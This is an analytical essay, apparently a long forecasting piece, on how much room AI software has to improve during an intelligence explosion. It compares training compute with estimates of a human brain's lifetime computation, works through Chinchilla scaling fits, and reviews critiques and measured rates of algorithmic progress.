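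Fast progress would also change the amount of compute at which we should measure absolute headroom. If software improves eight times as fast, developers can't keep taking four months for each training run. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. At eight times the pace, a run on the same chips gets an eighth of the compute, or about 0.9 OOMs less. They assume developers use some of the software improvement to train models faster instead of making them better. This hardly changes their results, with the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at 57% with the change and 56% without it.

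Absolute headroom limits total progress, but how long that progress takes depends mainly on how fast the AIs do research. In the simulation, doubling the initial speed of software progress halves the length of the whole explosion. Progress could also fade long before software nears its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress.

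## Estimating how far the compute for human-level AI could fall

To estimate capability-relative headroom for human-level AI, a forecaster has to define human level and estimate how much training compute today's software would need to reach it. The headroom is the ratio of that estimate to the least compute that any software could need. Nobody knows how to calculate this minimum, so forecasters instead use the smallest amount they know to be enough.

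If some learner has reached capability K with B FLOP, the best possible software needs at most B. Therefore

D(K) ≥ log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(K) / B ]

Forecasters compare today's software with a human learner. The true headroom is at least as large as the gap between them and could be much larger.

### The gap between AI training and a human lifetime

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses about 1e24 FLOP over thirty years of learning. Davidson and Houlden, who credit the argument to the researcher Carl Shulman, compare this with the 1e28 FLOP they assume for training ASARA, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. Forethought's essay on physical limits instead compares it with an assumed 1e29 FLOP for GPT-6, a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude.

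The extra order of magnitude comes entirely from the assumed size of the training run. Davidson and Houlden's 1e28 FLOP is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest AI company could achieve by the end of the decade. The essay gets 1e29 FLOP by assuming that training compute grows by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It appeared in March 2025, well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so its figure is an extrapolation. Both numbers are guesses about how much compute a company will have, and neither is based on evidence about how efficiently software learns. If the first ASARA took 1e27 FLOP, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude.

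The GPT-6 estimate also doesn't hold capability fixed. The essay assumes only that each of GPT-6's computations is as useful as one of a brain's, not that GPT-6 can do everything a person can. If GPT-6 falls short of human level, the same software would need more than 1e29 FLOP to reach it, and the gap would be larger than 5 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden make the same assumption about ASARA. Without some such assumption, comparing the training compute would be unfair, because an AI that needed a hundred brains' worth of compute to match one expert would not really have matched the brain. They chose the assumption to fit their definition of ASARA, since it makes their developer's 1e21 FLOP/s equivalent to a million brains, enough to replace each of 1,000 researchers with the 30 fast copies it requires.

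We can roughly calculate how much the gap depends on ASARA's usefulness per FLOP relative to a brain. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that ten times more effective training compute raises an AI's useful output per runtime FLOP by about 1.5 OOMs. If ASARA were only a tenth as useful per FLOP as a brain, its developer would need about 0.7 OOMs more training compute to make up the difference, and the gap would be 4.7 OOMs. If ASARA were ten times as useful per FLOP as a brain, the gap would be 3.3 OOMs.

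### How much computation a brain does

The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

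Carlsmith's main method, explained in his shorter summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), is to count signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of one arrival takes about 1 FLOP. He allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. That is 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, enough for many models of what determines whether a neuron fires.

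Every order of magnitude added to the brain's FLOP/s takes one away from the gap:

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Gap from ASARA at 1e28 FLOP | Gap from GPT-6 at 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 6 OOMs | 7 OOMs |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 4 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | none | none |

In the last row, a human lifetime takes more compute than either training run, so the brain is not evidence that training could take less compute.

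Davidson and Houlden put the gap at 2–6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which is what Carlsmith's range gives if training ASARA takes exactly 1e28 FLOP. But they also mean their range to cover uncertainty about ASARA's training compute, so it looks too narrow. Allowing for one OOM of uncertainty either way in that compute would widen the range to 1–7 OOMs.

The assumption about a brain's runtime compute also widens the range of gaps. If a brain does 1e17 FLOP/s, the developer's 1e21 FLOP/s equals only 10,000 brains, so ASARA would have to be about a hundred times as useful per FLOP as a brain to meet its definition. By the rough conversion above, the gap of 2 OOMs would then shrink to about 0.7. If a brain does only 1e13 FLOP/s, ASARA could meet its definition while being a hundredth as useful per FLOP, and the gap of 6 OOMs would grow to about 7.3. The assumed length of a lifetime matters much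 less, since counting twenty years of learning instead of thirty changes the gap by less than 0.2 OOMs.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing than those for a higher one. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so software may not need to model each one. Brains also had to fit in a skull and use little energy, and evolution could not redesign them from scratch. In support of a higher number, researchers have trained an artificial network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and using that much computation for every neuron would take about 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also calls the compute needed for learning a significant source of uncertainty, which is a particular weakness for the lifetime estimate because it is supposed to measure learning.

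Carlsmith's other methods don't narrow the range much. One starts from an image-recognition network that uses 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. He then guesses what fraction of the brain does comparable work and how much larger the network would have to be to match a person. This gives 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but he describes some of the inputs as very made-up. Scaling up from networks that imitate the retina gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

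Many earlier writers estimated between 1e12 and 1e17 operations per second. Most of them also multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate, so a flaw in that method would make all of those estimates wrong. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

### Whether to count evolution as training

A newborn's brain has a structure and ways of learning that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, whereas developers usually start training a large model from random numbers. Perhaps evolution's computation should therefore count as part of the brain's training. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that animals' nervous systems had performed about 1e41 FLOP over the course of evolution. If we include this, human intelligence took 13 OOMs more compute than ASARA, so AI has no efficiency gap with humans to close.

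Capability-relative headroom counts only the compute needed to train a system with the best possible software, not the compute needed to find that software. AI developers' training compute figures also exclude research. GPT-4's figure, for example, leaves out the experiments that led to the Transformer. If evolution's main product was a good learning algorithm, its computation counts as research compute, and a comparison that includes it would also have to include the compute used for AI research.

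This reply would fail if evolution had done most of the learning and stored the results in our genes. The genome seems too small for that. Davidson and Houlden put its capacity at about 1e9 bits, or at most one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Genes can specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts, but not the strength of every connection, so the genome is more like the program that trains a model than the trained model.

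The objection is stronger as a warning about what people will achieve. Headroom depends on the best software that could exist, which people may never find. If finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's took a search on the scale of evolution, the 4 OOMs would be possible but out of reach in practice. Carlsmith also distinguishes the compute that would be enough for a task from the compute that would be enough with software people could actually create.

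A related problem is that people learn from teachers and books, and so rely on computation done in other brains. Language models learn from many of the same books, and the usual training figures leave out the work of writing them. The comparison is therefore fair on this point as long as we leave out the work of producing the data for both people and AI. If a developer uses a large amount of compute to generate training data, we have to add that compute to the AI's total, just as we had to count the larger model's training in distillation.

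### Whether people really learn so much more efficiently

People need far less data than AI, which can make the brain comparison seem more certain than it is. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), over 100,000 times as many.

Part of this difference comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and how other people are likely to behave. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) tested how much such knowledge helps by altering a simple game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. With the main visual clues hidden, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes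 to over twenty. Hiding what the objects were hardly affected a learning algorithm, which had no such prior knowledge.

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which word counts leave out. But sensory data probably can't explain the whole difference, because people born blind receive far less of it and still learn to talk and reason about as well as anyone else.

The lifetime estimate avoids the problem with the driving example because it counts all thirty years. It also compares compute rather than data, and reducing one can increase the other. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, a brain uses 1e15 FLOP for each second of experience, far more than a language model uses for each token. The brain may need little data because it does so much computation on each piece. Developers could imitate this by using larger models, training repeatedly on the same data, or having an AI practise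 in a simulation it has learned. These methods would save data but could require more total compute.

Even a real 100,000-fold difference in data wouldn't show that the compute for human-level AI could fall by 5 OOMs. If the difference in data is smaller than it looks, the 4 OOM gap in compute still remains, because it comes from dividing 1e28 by 1e24.

### What "human level" means for an uneven AI

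AI systems can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so a forecaster has to say which abilities K includes. Carlsmith considers one task at a time. Even if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for a great physicist's work and also for a great novelist's, one AI with 1e15 FLOP/s might not be able to do both.

Davidson and Houlden's K is narrower. ASARA has to speed up AI research as much as their imagined copies of human researchers would, but they expect its strengths and weaknesses to be very different from a person's. A brain spends part of its computation on things ASARA doesn't need to do, such as walking and recognising smells, so 1e24 FLOP may be more than ASARA needs. But an AI that writes excellent code and chooses poor experiments may not qualify as ASARA. The compute needed to train ASARA would then depend on what it takes to improve the AI's judgement.

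The compute needed for human-level image recognition depends on the test. By 2020, a network using 1e9 FLOP per image was about as accurate as people on a standard test with 1,000 categories. But people can probably recognise more than 10,000 categories, and networks did much worse on unfamiliar photographs, with performance falling by 40 to 45% on one set of real-world images. Carlsmith notes that a model that did better on such photographs, though still imperfectly, used about 100 times as much compute as the original classifier. Another network, which located several objects in each image, used 300 times as much. The runtime compute needed for "human-level vision" could therefore differ by more than 2 OOMs between tests.

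### How far below the brain the compute could go

The brain shows that a certain amount of compute is enough for human-level intelligence, but not that this amount is the minimum. Carlsmith compares his estimate of the brain's compute to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know. If it has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. Davidson and Houlden list several ways software might learn more efficiently than a brain. One is a better balance between the brain's size and the amount of data it learns from, which might save 4 to 5 OOMs of compute at the same performance.

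The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, an AI that matched people on those tasks could not run on much less compute than a brain, though it might still learn them with much less training than a person.

The only hard minimum Davidson and Houlden give for the compute of training itself is one GPT-4 forward pass, which they think could never be enough to train human-level AI. A forward pass takes about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but if it uses 500 billion parameters at a time, a forward pass takes 1e12 FLOP, which a brain does in a thousandth of a second.

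This bound is very loose. Starting from ASARA at 1e28 FLOP, it rules out savings of 16 OOMs or more, while the brain comparison suggests that at least 4 are possible. Davidson and Houlden rely on the implausibility of learning so much from so little computation, rather than deriving the bound.

A stronger bound requires a stricter definition of software. Carlsmith uses the word broadly enough to include trained models. If the best possible software can include a finished model, the developer can copy it and do no training, so the minimum training compute is zero. Davidson and Houlden raise a version of this problem when they say that, in the limit, programmers or AI itself could write knowledge directly into an AI instead of having it learn. To get a meaningful minimum, we have to limit what the program contains before training, perhaps to the 1e9 bits of a genome, or count the compute that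 produced its contents.

Even with such a limit, it is hard to raise the minimum much. A learner has to do some computation on the data it learns from. Davidson and Houlden count about 1e9 data points for a person, one for every second of thirty years. At 1,000 FLOP each, processing them takes 1e12 FLOP, no more than the forward pass. At a million FLOP each, it takes 1e15 FLOP, which would still allow ASARA's training compute to fall by 13 OOMs. Nobody has a theory of the minimum computation per data point or the minimum number of data points.

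Christiano's view would give a much tighter bound if an AI had to practise long tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of reviewing a scientific paper within a week. A week at 1e15 FLOP/s is 6e20 FLOP. If no software could do the task with much less compute, and if an AI had to attempt it at least once in training, ASARA's training compute could fall by only about 7 OOMs. Both conditions are doubtful. The brain may be close to maximally efficient at seeing and moving but not at judging papers, and an AI might learn to write a review from shorter tasks.

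Physics doesn't set a minimum number of operations that a learner better than the brain would need. Landauer's limit only sets a maximum on how many irreversible operations the brain can perform with the energy it uses. Anders Sandberg put that maximum at about 2e22 a second, in a calculation that Carlsmith cites.

### Why the estimate needs a date

Each time software becomes ten times as efficient at reaching K, capability-relative headroom falls by 1 OOM, because F₀⁻¹(K), the compute that current software needs, falls while the minimum possible compute stays the same. An estimate of this headroom therefore applies only to the software used as its starting point.

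Davidson and Houlden use an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency improves by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Suppose a developer first trains ASARA in 2030 with 1e28 FLOP. At that rate, training it with 2025 software would have taken 2.5 OOMs more compute, or about 3e30 FLOP. The gap between training compute and the compute of a human lifetime would then be 6.5 OOMs in 2025, 4 in 2030, and 3 in 2032 if progress continues at the same pace. Someone who mistakenly read the 4 OOMs as the gap in 2025 and subtracted five years of progress would expect only 1.5 OOMs to remain in 2030.

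Davidson and Houlden make this kind of adjustment to their figure for absolute headroom. One version of their simulation starts before ASARA exists and models about five years of gradual automation. They add 3 OOMs for software progress during those years, which raises their range from 6 to 16 OOMs to 9 to 19.

Buying more chips doesn't change the headroom at a given date, but it can change the headroom when ASARA arrives. With more compute than expected, a developer could train ASARA sooner, using a larger training run and less efficient software, so the gap to the brain would be wider. If software improves faster than expected, a smaller run would be enough and the gap would be narrower. An estimate of "headroom from ASARA" therefore needs to state the training compute as well as the date. If software efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, one estimate can give a gap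 of 5 orders of magnitude and another a gap of 4 for the same capability and the same limit, because the first starts from software that is two years older.

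## Estimating how far capability could rise at fixed compute

Forecasters have one example of efficient learning, the brain, but absolute headroom depends on the best learning possible, of which they have no example. They therefore have to argue from the ways in which human learning falls short, as Davidson and Houlden do in their paper for Forethought. They list seven possible improvements on human learning and estimate a total gain of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs). They then add the 2 to 6 OOMs by which human learning beats ASARA's training, for a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

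They present the total as absolute headroom, a limit on how far capability could rise at fixed compute. But much of their argument is about reaching the same capability with less compute. The total therefore depends not only on the size of the seven gains but also on converting between the two measures, which they don't do.

### Seven possible improvements on human learning

The largest gain comes from changing the brain's ratio of parameters to data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that language models use compute best when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as its parameters and its 1e9 seconds of learning as data points. By the Chinchilla rule, a brain should have 2e15 data points, which would take 63 million years to collect at one per second. A much smaller model trained on more data might therefore perform as well as a brain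 with far less training compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate this gain at 10 to 100,000 times. The range is wide because a brain may follow quite different rules from a language model.

People also learn a great deal that is unrelated to their work. A machine-learning researcher spends at most eight hours a day studying, and some of that time has gone to unrelated subjects such as poetry and history. An AI could study relevant material all day, for a gain of 3 to 10 times. It could also learn from better material. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher who presents the material carefully, and AI could prepare still better lessons, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. Davidson and Houlden estimate a gain of 3 to 300 times from better material.

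Biology also restricts how a brain can learn. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain, and it can't use the same set of connection strengths in several places, as a Transformer does. Each synapse changes according to what happens near it, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter in response to the whole network's error. Escaping these restrictions might make learning 3 to 100 times more efficient, although AI chips have their own restrictions, such as slow access to memory. Evolution also searches blindly, which is why the giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up to end near where it started. A designed learning algorithm might be 3 to 30 times better, and could be far more complicated than anything that fits in a genome.

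The last two gains concern differences between people and cooperation between them. Combining the best gene variants might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning with a gain of about 30 points, so 100 points correspond to about ten times the computation. Copies of an AI could also cooperate better than people by exchanging their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words.

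| Possible improvement | Gain over human learning | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the learner's size | 10 to 100,000 times | Same ability with less compute |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Same ability with less compute |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Some of each |
| No biological restrictions | 3 to 100 times | Direction not stated |
| Best human gene variants combined | 3 to 10 times | More ability with the same compute |
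| Better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Direction not stated |
| Better cooperation between copies | 3 to 10 times | More ability, but for a team |

### Which way each argument points

The right-hand column shows what each argument holds fixed. The case for more data holds performance fixed, because Davidson and Houlden ask how much less compute would produce a model as good as the brain. It is therefore evidence about capability-relative headroom.

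The estimate from human variation works in the opposite direction. It starts with a gain of 100 IQ points and converts that into the extra computation an ordinary brain would need to achieve it. We defined absolute headroom the same way, but with today's software in place of the ordinary brain. The lower end of the paper's range, a factor of three, corresponds to about 48 IQ points.

The argument about relevant data starts from a saving in compute, but it also applies to raising capability at fixed compute. If two thirds of a learner's education contributes nothing to its work, cutting that part saves two thirds of the compute, whether the learner is a beginner or an expert. The saved compute can then be used to train the learner further, provided that it doesn't run out of relevant material.

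Better data could both reduce the compute an AI needs to reach a given capability and raise the capability it can reach with fixed compute. Good teaching has the first effect, because it helps a student reach the same standard sooner. Demonstrations of superhuman play or research could have the second, by taking an AI to a standard that no human teacher could, however long the training lasted. For the biological restrictions and the better algorithm, Davidson and Houlden give reasons to expect improvement but don't say what it would consist of. One of their examples, writing knowledge directly into an AI, mainly saves the compute needed to learn things that somebody already knows.

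Better cooperation makes a group of trained models more capable without further training, so it belongs with runtime compute and the number of copies. An estimate of how capable a single model could become should leave it out.

Only a small part of the total gain directly supports an estimate of how far capability could rise at fixed compute. There is an argument that human variation and cooperation give more ability at the same compute, and together they multiply to between 9 and 100 times, or 1 to 2 OOMs. More data and relevant data save compute instead, and come to 1.5 to 6 OOMs. The other three gains add 1.4 to 6 OOMs, but whether they raise ability or save compute is mixed or unspecified.

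We can't treat the total as the amount by which compute could fall at fixed capability, because cutting the compute of a human lifetime by 10 OOMs would leave 1e14 FLOP, which a brain does in a tenth of a second. If we treat it as room for capability to rise at fixed compute, the arguments about saving compute count in full only if their gains hold at abilities far above human level, where nobody has measured them. The total underestimates absolute headroom if the gains grow with ability, and overestimates it if they shrink.

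### The undertrained brain, worked through

The gain from more data is the only one of the seven that comes with a formula, so we can calculate it in both directions. The Chinchilla paper fitted an equation for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. DeepMind's fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

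A model with the brain's proportions has an N of 1e14 and a D of 1e9, and training it takes 6e23 FLOP. The parameter term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.240, so the loss above E is 1.247, almost all of it due to the shortage of data.

The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute is the one where adding 1% more parameters helps as much as adding 1% more data. That happens when αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. Solving this with the two loss terms constrained to add up to 1.247 gives about 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens. Training this model takes 1.3e19 FLOP, which is 47,000 times (4.7 OOMs) less than 6e23. Davidson and Houlden first read a little over 5 OOMs off a chart, then report 4.5 OOMs from a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu.

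With compute fixed at 6e23 FLOP, the best split is about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which lowers the loss above E from 1.247 to 0.239. To express this improvement as absolute headroom, we need to estimate how much compute a brain-like learner would need to reach the same loss, which depends on how that learner grows.

If it keeps the brain's ratio of one data point to 100,000 parameters, it needs a brain about 360 times as large and must learn for 360 times as long, or some 11,000 years. This takes 7.9e28 FLOP, so the gain is 5.1 OOMs. If the brain stays the same size and only learns for longer, it needs about 400 times as much data, or 12,000 years, and the gain is 2.6 OOMs. If the brain only gets larger and keeps its thirty years of data, it never does as well, because even an infinitely large brain would still have the data term of 1.240. The gain in this case has no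 finite value.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data in DeepMind's paper from one of its graphs and found that the published equation fitted it poorly. Their fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Repeating the calculation with these values gives the right-hand column below.

| Calculation | DeepMind's coefficients | Replication |
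|---|---|---|
| Compute saved at equal loss | 4.7 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |
| Gain at fixed compute, if size and data grow together | 5.1 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs |
| Gain at fixed compute, if only data grow | 2.6 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
| Gain at fixed compute, if only size grows | No finite value | No finite value |

The saving at equal loss hardly changes, but the order of the first two rows reverses. In DeepMind's fit, extra compute lowers the loss slightly faster for well-proportioned models than for brain-shaped ones, so the gap between them widens as models improve. In the replication, the gap narrows slightly. This follows the rule about slopes from the worked example with two straight lines, but the slopes here differ too little to matter much.

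How the brain-like learner grows matters far more. A brain is one point on the graph, with one size and one length of education, and that point is enough to estimate capability-relative headroom. Estimating absolute headroom requires a whole curve, so the estimator has to decide what "human learning with more compute" would mean. Our definition lets the baseline use its compute as efficiently as it can. If the brain could grow but not shrink, a longer education would be the most efficient option, and the gain would be 2.6 OOMs, about half the 5 OOMs at the top of the published range. If it could also shrink, it would have the best proportions of size and education, and there would be no gain.

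The answer also depends on what counts as a data point. If a brain takes in ten data points a second instead of one, the saving at equal loss falls from 4.7 OOMs to 3.9, with the brain's compute still calculated as 6 × N × D.

More fundamentally, the equation may not apply to brains. Taken literally, it implies that a model smaller than GPT-2, which a single H100 chip could train in about four hours, would match a human. The equation describes Transformers that predict text, and a person is plainly much better than a Transformer with 1e14 parameters trained on 1e9 tokens would be. If the equation did apply to brains, one of this size would also have offered little evolutionary advantage, because the loss above E would have been only 2% higher for a brain a hundredth as large.

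Human variation also conflicts with the equation. Davidson and Houlden suppose that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would be worth 30 IQ points. If the extra computation came from a brain twice as large, the equation would predict a reduction of about 0.1% in the loss above E. Either brains benefit much more from size than the equation implies, in which case they are also less undertrained than it implies, or the 30 points need another explanation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best proportions may be completely different from a language model's. Their lower bound of 10 is their judgement of how much of the calculated gain would remain.

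### From seven gains to a range of 6 to 16

Multiplying the lower bounds of the seven gains gives 7,290, or about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the upper bounds gives 9e13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden start from this range but reduce the 14 to 10, because 14 "seems extremely high" and because they may have counted some gains twice.

Some gains overlap. Removing irrelevant material is one way to improve data, and people with the best gene variants presumably owe part of their advantage to a better learning algorithm. If we therefore drop the gains from relevant data and human variation, the range becomes 3 to 12 OOMs. Overlap accounts for about half of the reduction at the top, and it should also have lowered the bottom, which they leave at 4. The rest of the reduction at the top reflects their sense that 14 is too many.

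Another reason to distrust both ends is that the total reaches 14 OOMs only if all seven gains are at their maximum, and 4 only if all are at their minimum. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs, with a median of 9. The midpoint of the published range of 4 to 10 is 7, so lowering the top from 14 to 10 also made the central estimate a hundred times smaller.

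Davidson and Houlden add the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. Their simulation treats all values in that range as equally likely and excludes any outside it.

The gap between ASARA and a human lifetime is capability-relative, but absolute headroom at the developer's 1e28 FLOP depends on how today's software, human-like learning and the best possible software compare at a level of ability no human has. The 2 to 6 OOMs are the distance between human-like learning and the best possible software at human level, so the sum is exact only if that distance stays the same at higher levels of ability.

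### Whether there is much room above the brain

Eight OOMs above the brain is well inside the range, but it can seem implausibly many. One objection is that a young child may already learn about as efficiently as anything could, even if better teaching and material would transform everything from the age of five or six. This would limit capability-relative headroom much more than absolute headroom. If nothing could shorten the first five years of a thirty-year education, training to human level would always take at least a sixth of 1e24 FLOP, and capability-relative headroom above the brain would be less than 1 OOM. But a developer with 1e28 FLOP would need only 0.002% of it for the equivalent of those five years and could spend the rest on learning that can improve, so absolute headroom could still be large. The objection also doesn't address whether a brain has too many synapses for the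 data it gets, which concerns the brain's design more than how well a child learns with it.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues more broadly that the brain leaves little room for improvement. He estimates that it performs 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second on about ten watts, while a graphics chip needs about 300 watts for similar work. He also calculates the minimum energy physics allows for sending signals along wires as long as the brain's and for operations as precise as a synapse's, and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size. If he is right, AI developers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match the brain.

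Most of this concerns hardware. A brain may use as little energy as possible for each operation and still perform far more operations than a task requires, and software efficiency depends only on the number of operations. Similarly, birds use energy very efficiently when they fly, but that tells us little about how fast an aircraft can go.

Cannell also argues that the brain's algorithms use nearly the fewest sequential steps possible. A person recognises an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step in the brain takes around ten milliseconds, so recognition takes a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. But an algorithm with few sequential steps can still involve a huge number of parallel operations. A method that needed a thousand sequential steps but far fewer operations overall would be useless to an animal with slow neurons, yet might suit a fast chip well. The brain's need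 to finish in few steps is an example of the biological restrictions that Davidson and Houlden expect AI to escape.

Cannell argues that prediction errors can fall no faster than a power law in training compute, and that brains and deep learning both already follow one. But two learners can improve at the same rate and still need very different amounts of compute. In the Chinchilla calculation, brain-shaped models and well-proportioned ones have loss curves with nearly the same slope, yet the compute they need differs by 4 to 5 OOMs.

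He limits his case to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing, and grants that brains are very inefficient at newer ones, such as multiplying large numbers. He excludes the methods people learn and invent, including those scientists use to discover theories and design algorithms. That is a large omission here, because ASARA's purpose is to design algorithms. He also excludes unconventional computers, such as quantum ones.

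Cannell thinks that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a model of its size in about a month on a thousand GPUs, or 3e23 to 3e24 FLOP. So he agrees that AI software could improve up to the brain's level, and disputes only how far it could go beyond that. Even if we fully accept his view of the brain's algorithm, and remove biological restrictions, human variation and the better learning algorithm from the list, the remaining gains from data and cooperation multiply to between 2.4 and 9.5 OOMs.

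In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell also argues that skilled video game programmers such as John Carmack fairly quickly got the most out of each new generation of hardware. If AI researchers did the same, a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would have little left to gain. But nobody knows the best possible program for an old games machine, so programmers may have reached the limit of what they could find rather than the limit of what was possible. AI developers also still cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year.

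Differences in productivity between people raise a problem for Cannell's view. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reader pointed out that Einstein was vastly more productive than an average person without using any more computation, and asked why software couldn't go further. One possible answer is that everyone carries harmful mutations and exceptional people carry fewer. Einstein would then be close to the best the human design can achieve without such mutations, leaving little room for improvement. The reader suggested other explanations, including that helpful mutations spread slowly and that greater intelligence trades off against other bodily functions. If either is right, evolution would not have finished improving the brain, and the gain from human variation could exceed a factor of ten.

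### Whether the range is too narrow

Other critics think Davidson and Houlden claim to know too much. Davidson and Houlden cap the gain from a better learning algorithm at 30 times, but they offer no argument against 300 or three million, and the known limits of physics don't rule out either. Raising that bound alone to three million would add 5 OOMs to the top of the range.

The numbers come mostly from conversations. In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, one of its authors explained that he had asked various people how learning might improve on the brain and how large they guessed each gain to be, then asked others to review the answers. He included the better learning algorithm after a reviewer remarked that there could be further fundamental improvements, because leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards. He agreed that the range should be much wider and that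 this would make very dramatic explosions more likely, and said that the researcher Lukas Finnveden had made a similar criticism.

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits their most uncertain input. They note that the gains from escaping biological restrictions and from a better algorithm could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. They also give a reason to doubt that the gains would be as large as they estimate, which is that AI researchers have achieved only much smaller gains so far.

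The range should therefore be wider at both ends. The top would be 20 OOMs if the 14 OOMs were left uncut, and the bottom would be a little over 4 if the three gains that Cannell's view excludes were removed. Both figures otherwise use the paper's numbers and still assume that savings at human level carry over in full to abilities far above it.

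## Checking an estimate against past progress

Researchers have measured how quickly AI software has improved since about 2012, and forecasters use these measurements to judge whether an estimate of headroom is plausible. Nearly all the measurements hold capability fixed and track how far the compute needed to reach it has fallen, so they are evidence about capability-relative headroom. Almost nobody has measured how much better models trained with the same compute have become, which we would need to know to check an estimate of absolute headroom.

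### How fast the compute for one capability has fallen

The most direct method is to choose a capability and find the least compute anyone needed to reach it each year. OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for the image-recognition test ImageNet. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, and found that by 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the training compute, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

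Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated a halving time of 9 months on the same test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. OpenAI's estimate of 16 months falls inside that interval, so the two results may be consistent.

In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated "catch-up" progress for language models, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. His median result was a 16-fold fall each year, according to Anson Ho's survey of the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That is far faster than the threefold rate he and his co-authors assumed in their draft treaty. At 20-fold a year, a capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today would come within the treaty's cap of 1e24 FLOP in about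 a year and a half, compared with a little over four years at the threefold rate.

These trends are noisy because few models reach any one level of capability. Ho mentions one fit that gives a 30,000-fold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a 244-million-fold saving every year, but Ho doubts that the difference between these two models reflects better software at all.

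A larger dataset also shows a steep fall. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It identifies the smallest training run that scored 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among ten major developers and model groups, the compute required fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, though the paper gives no details of that result.

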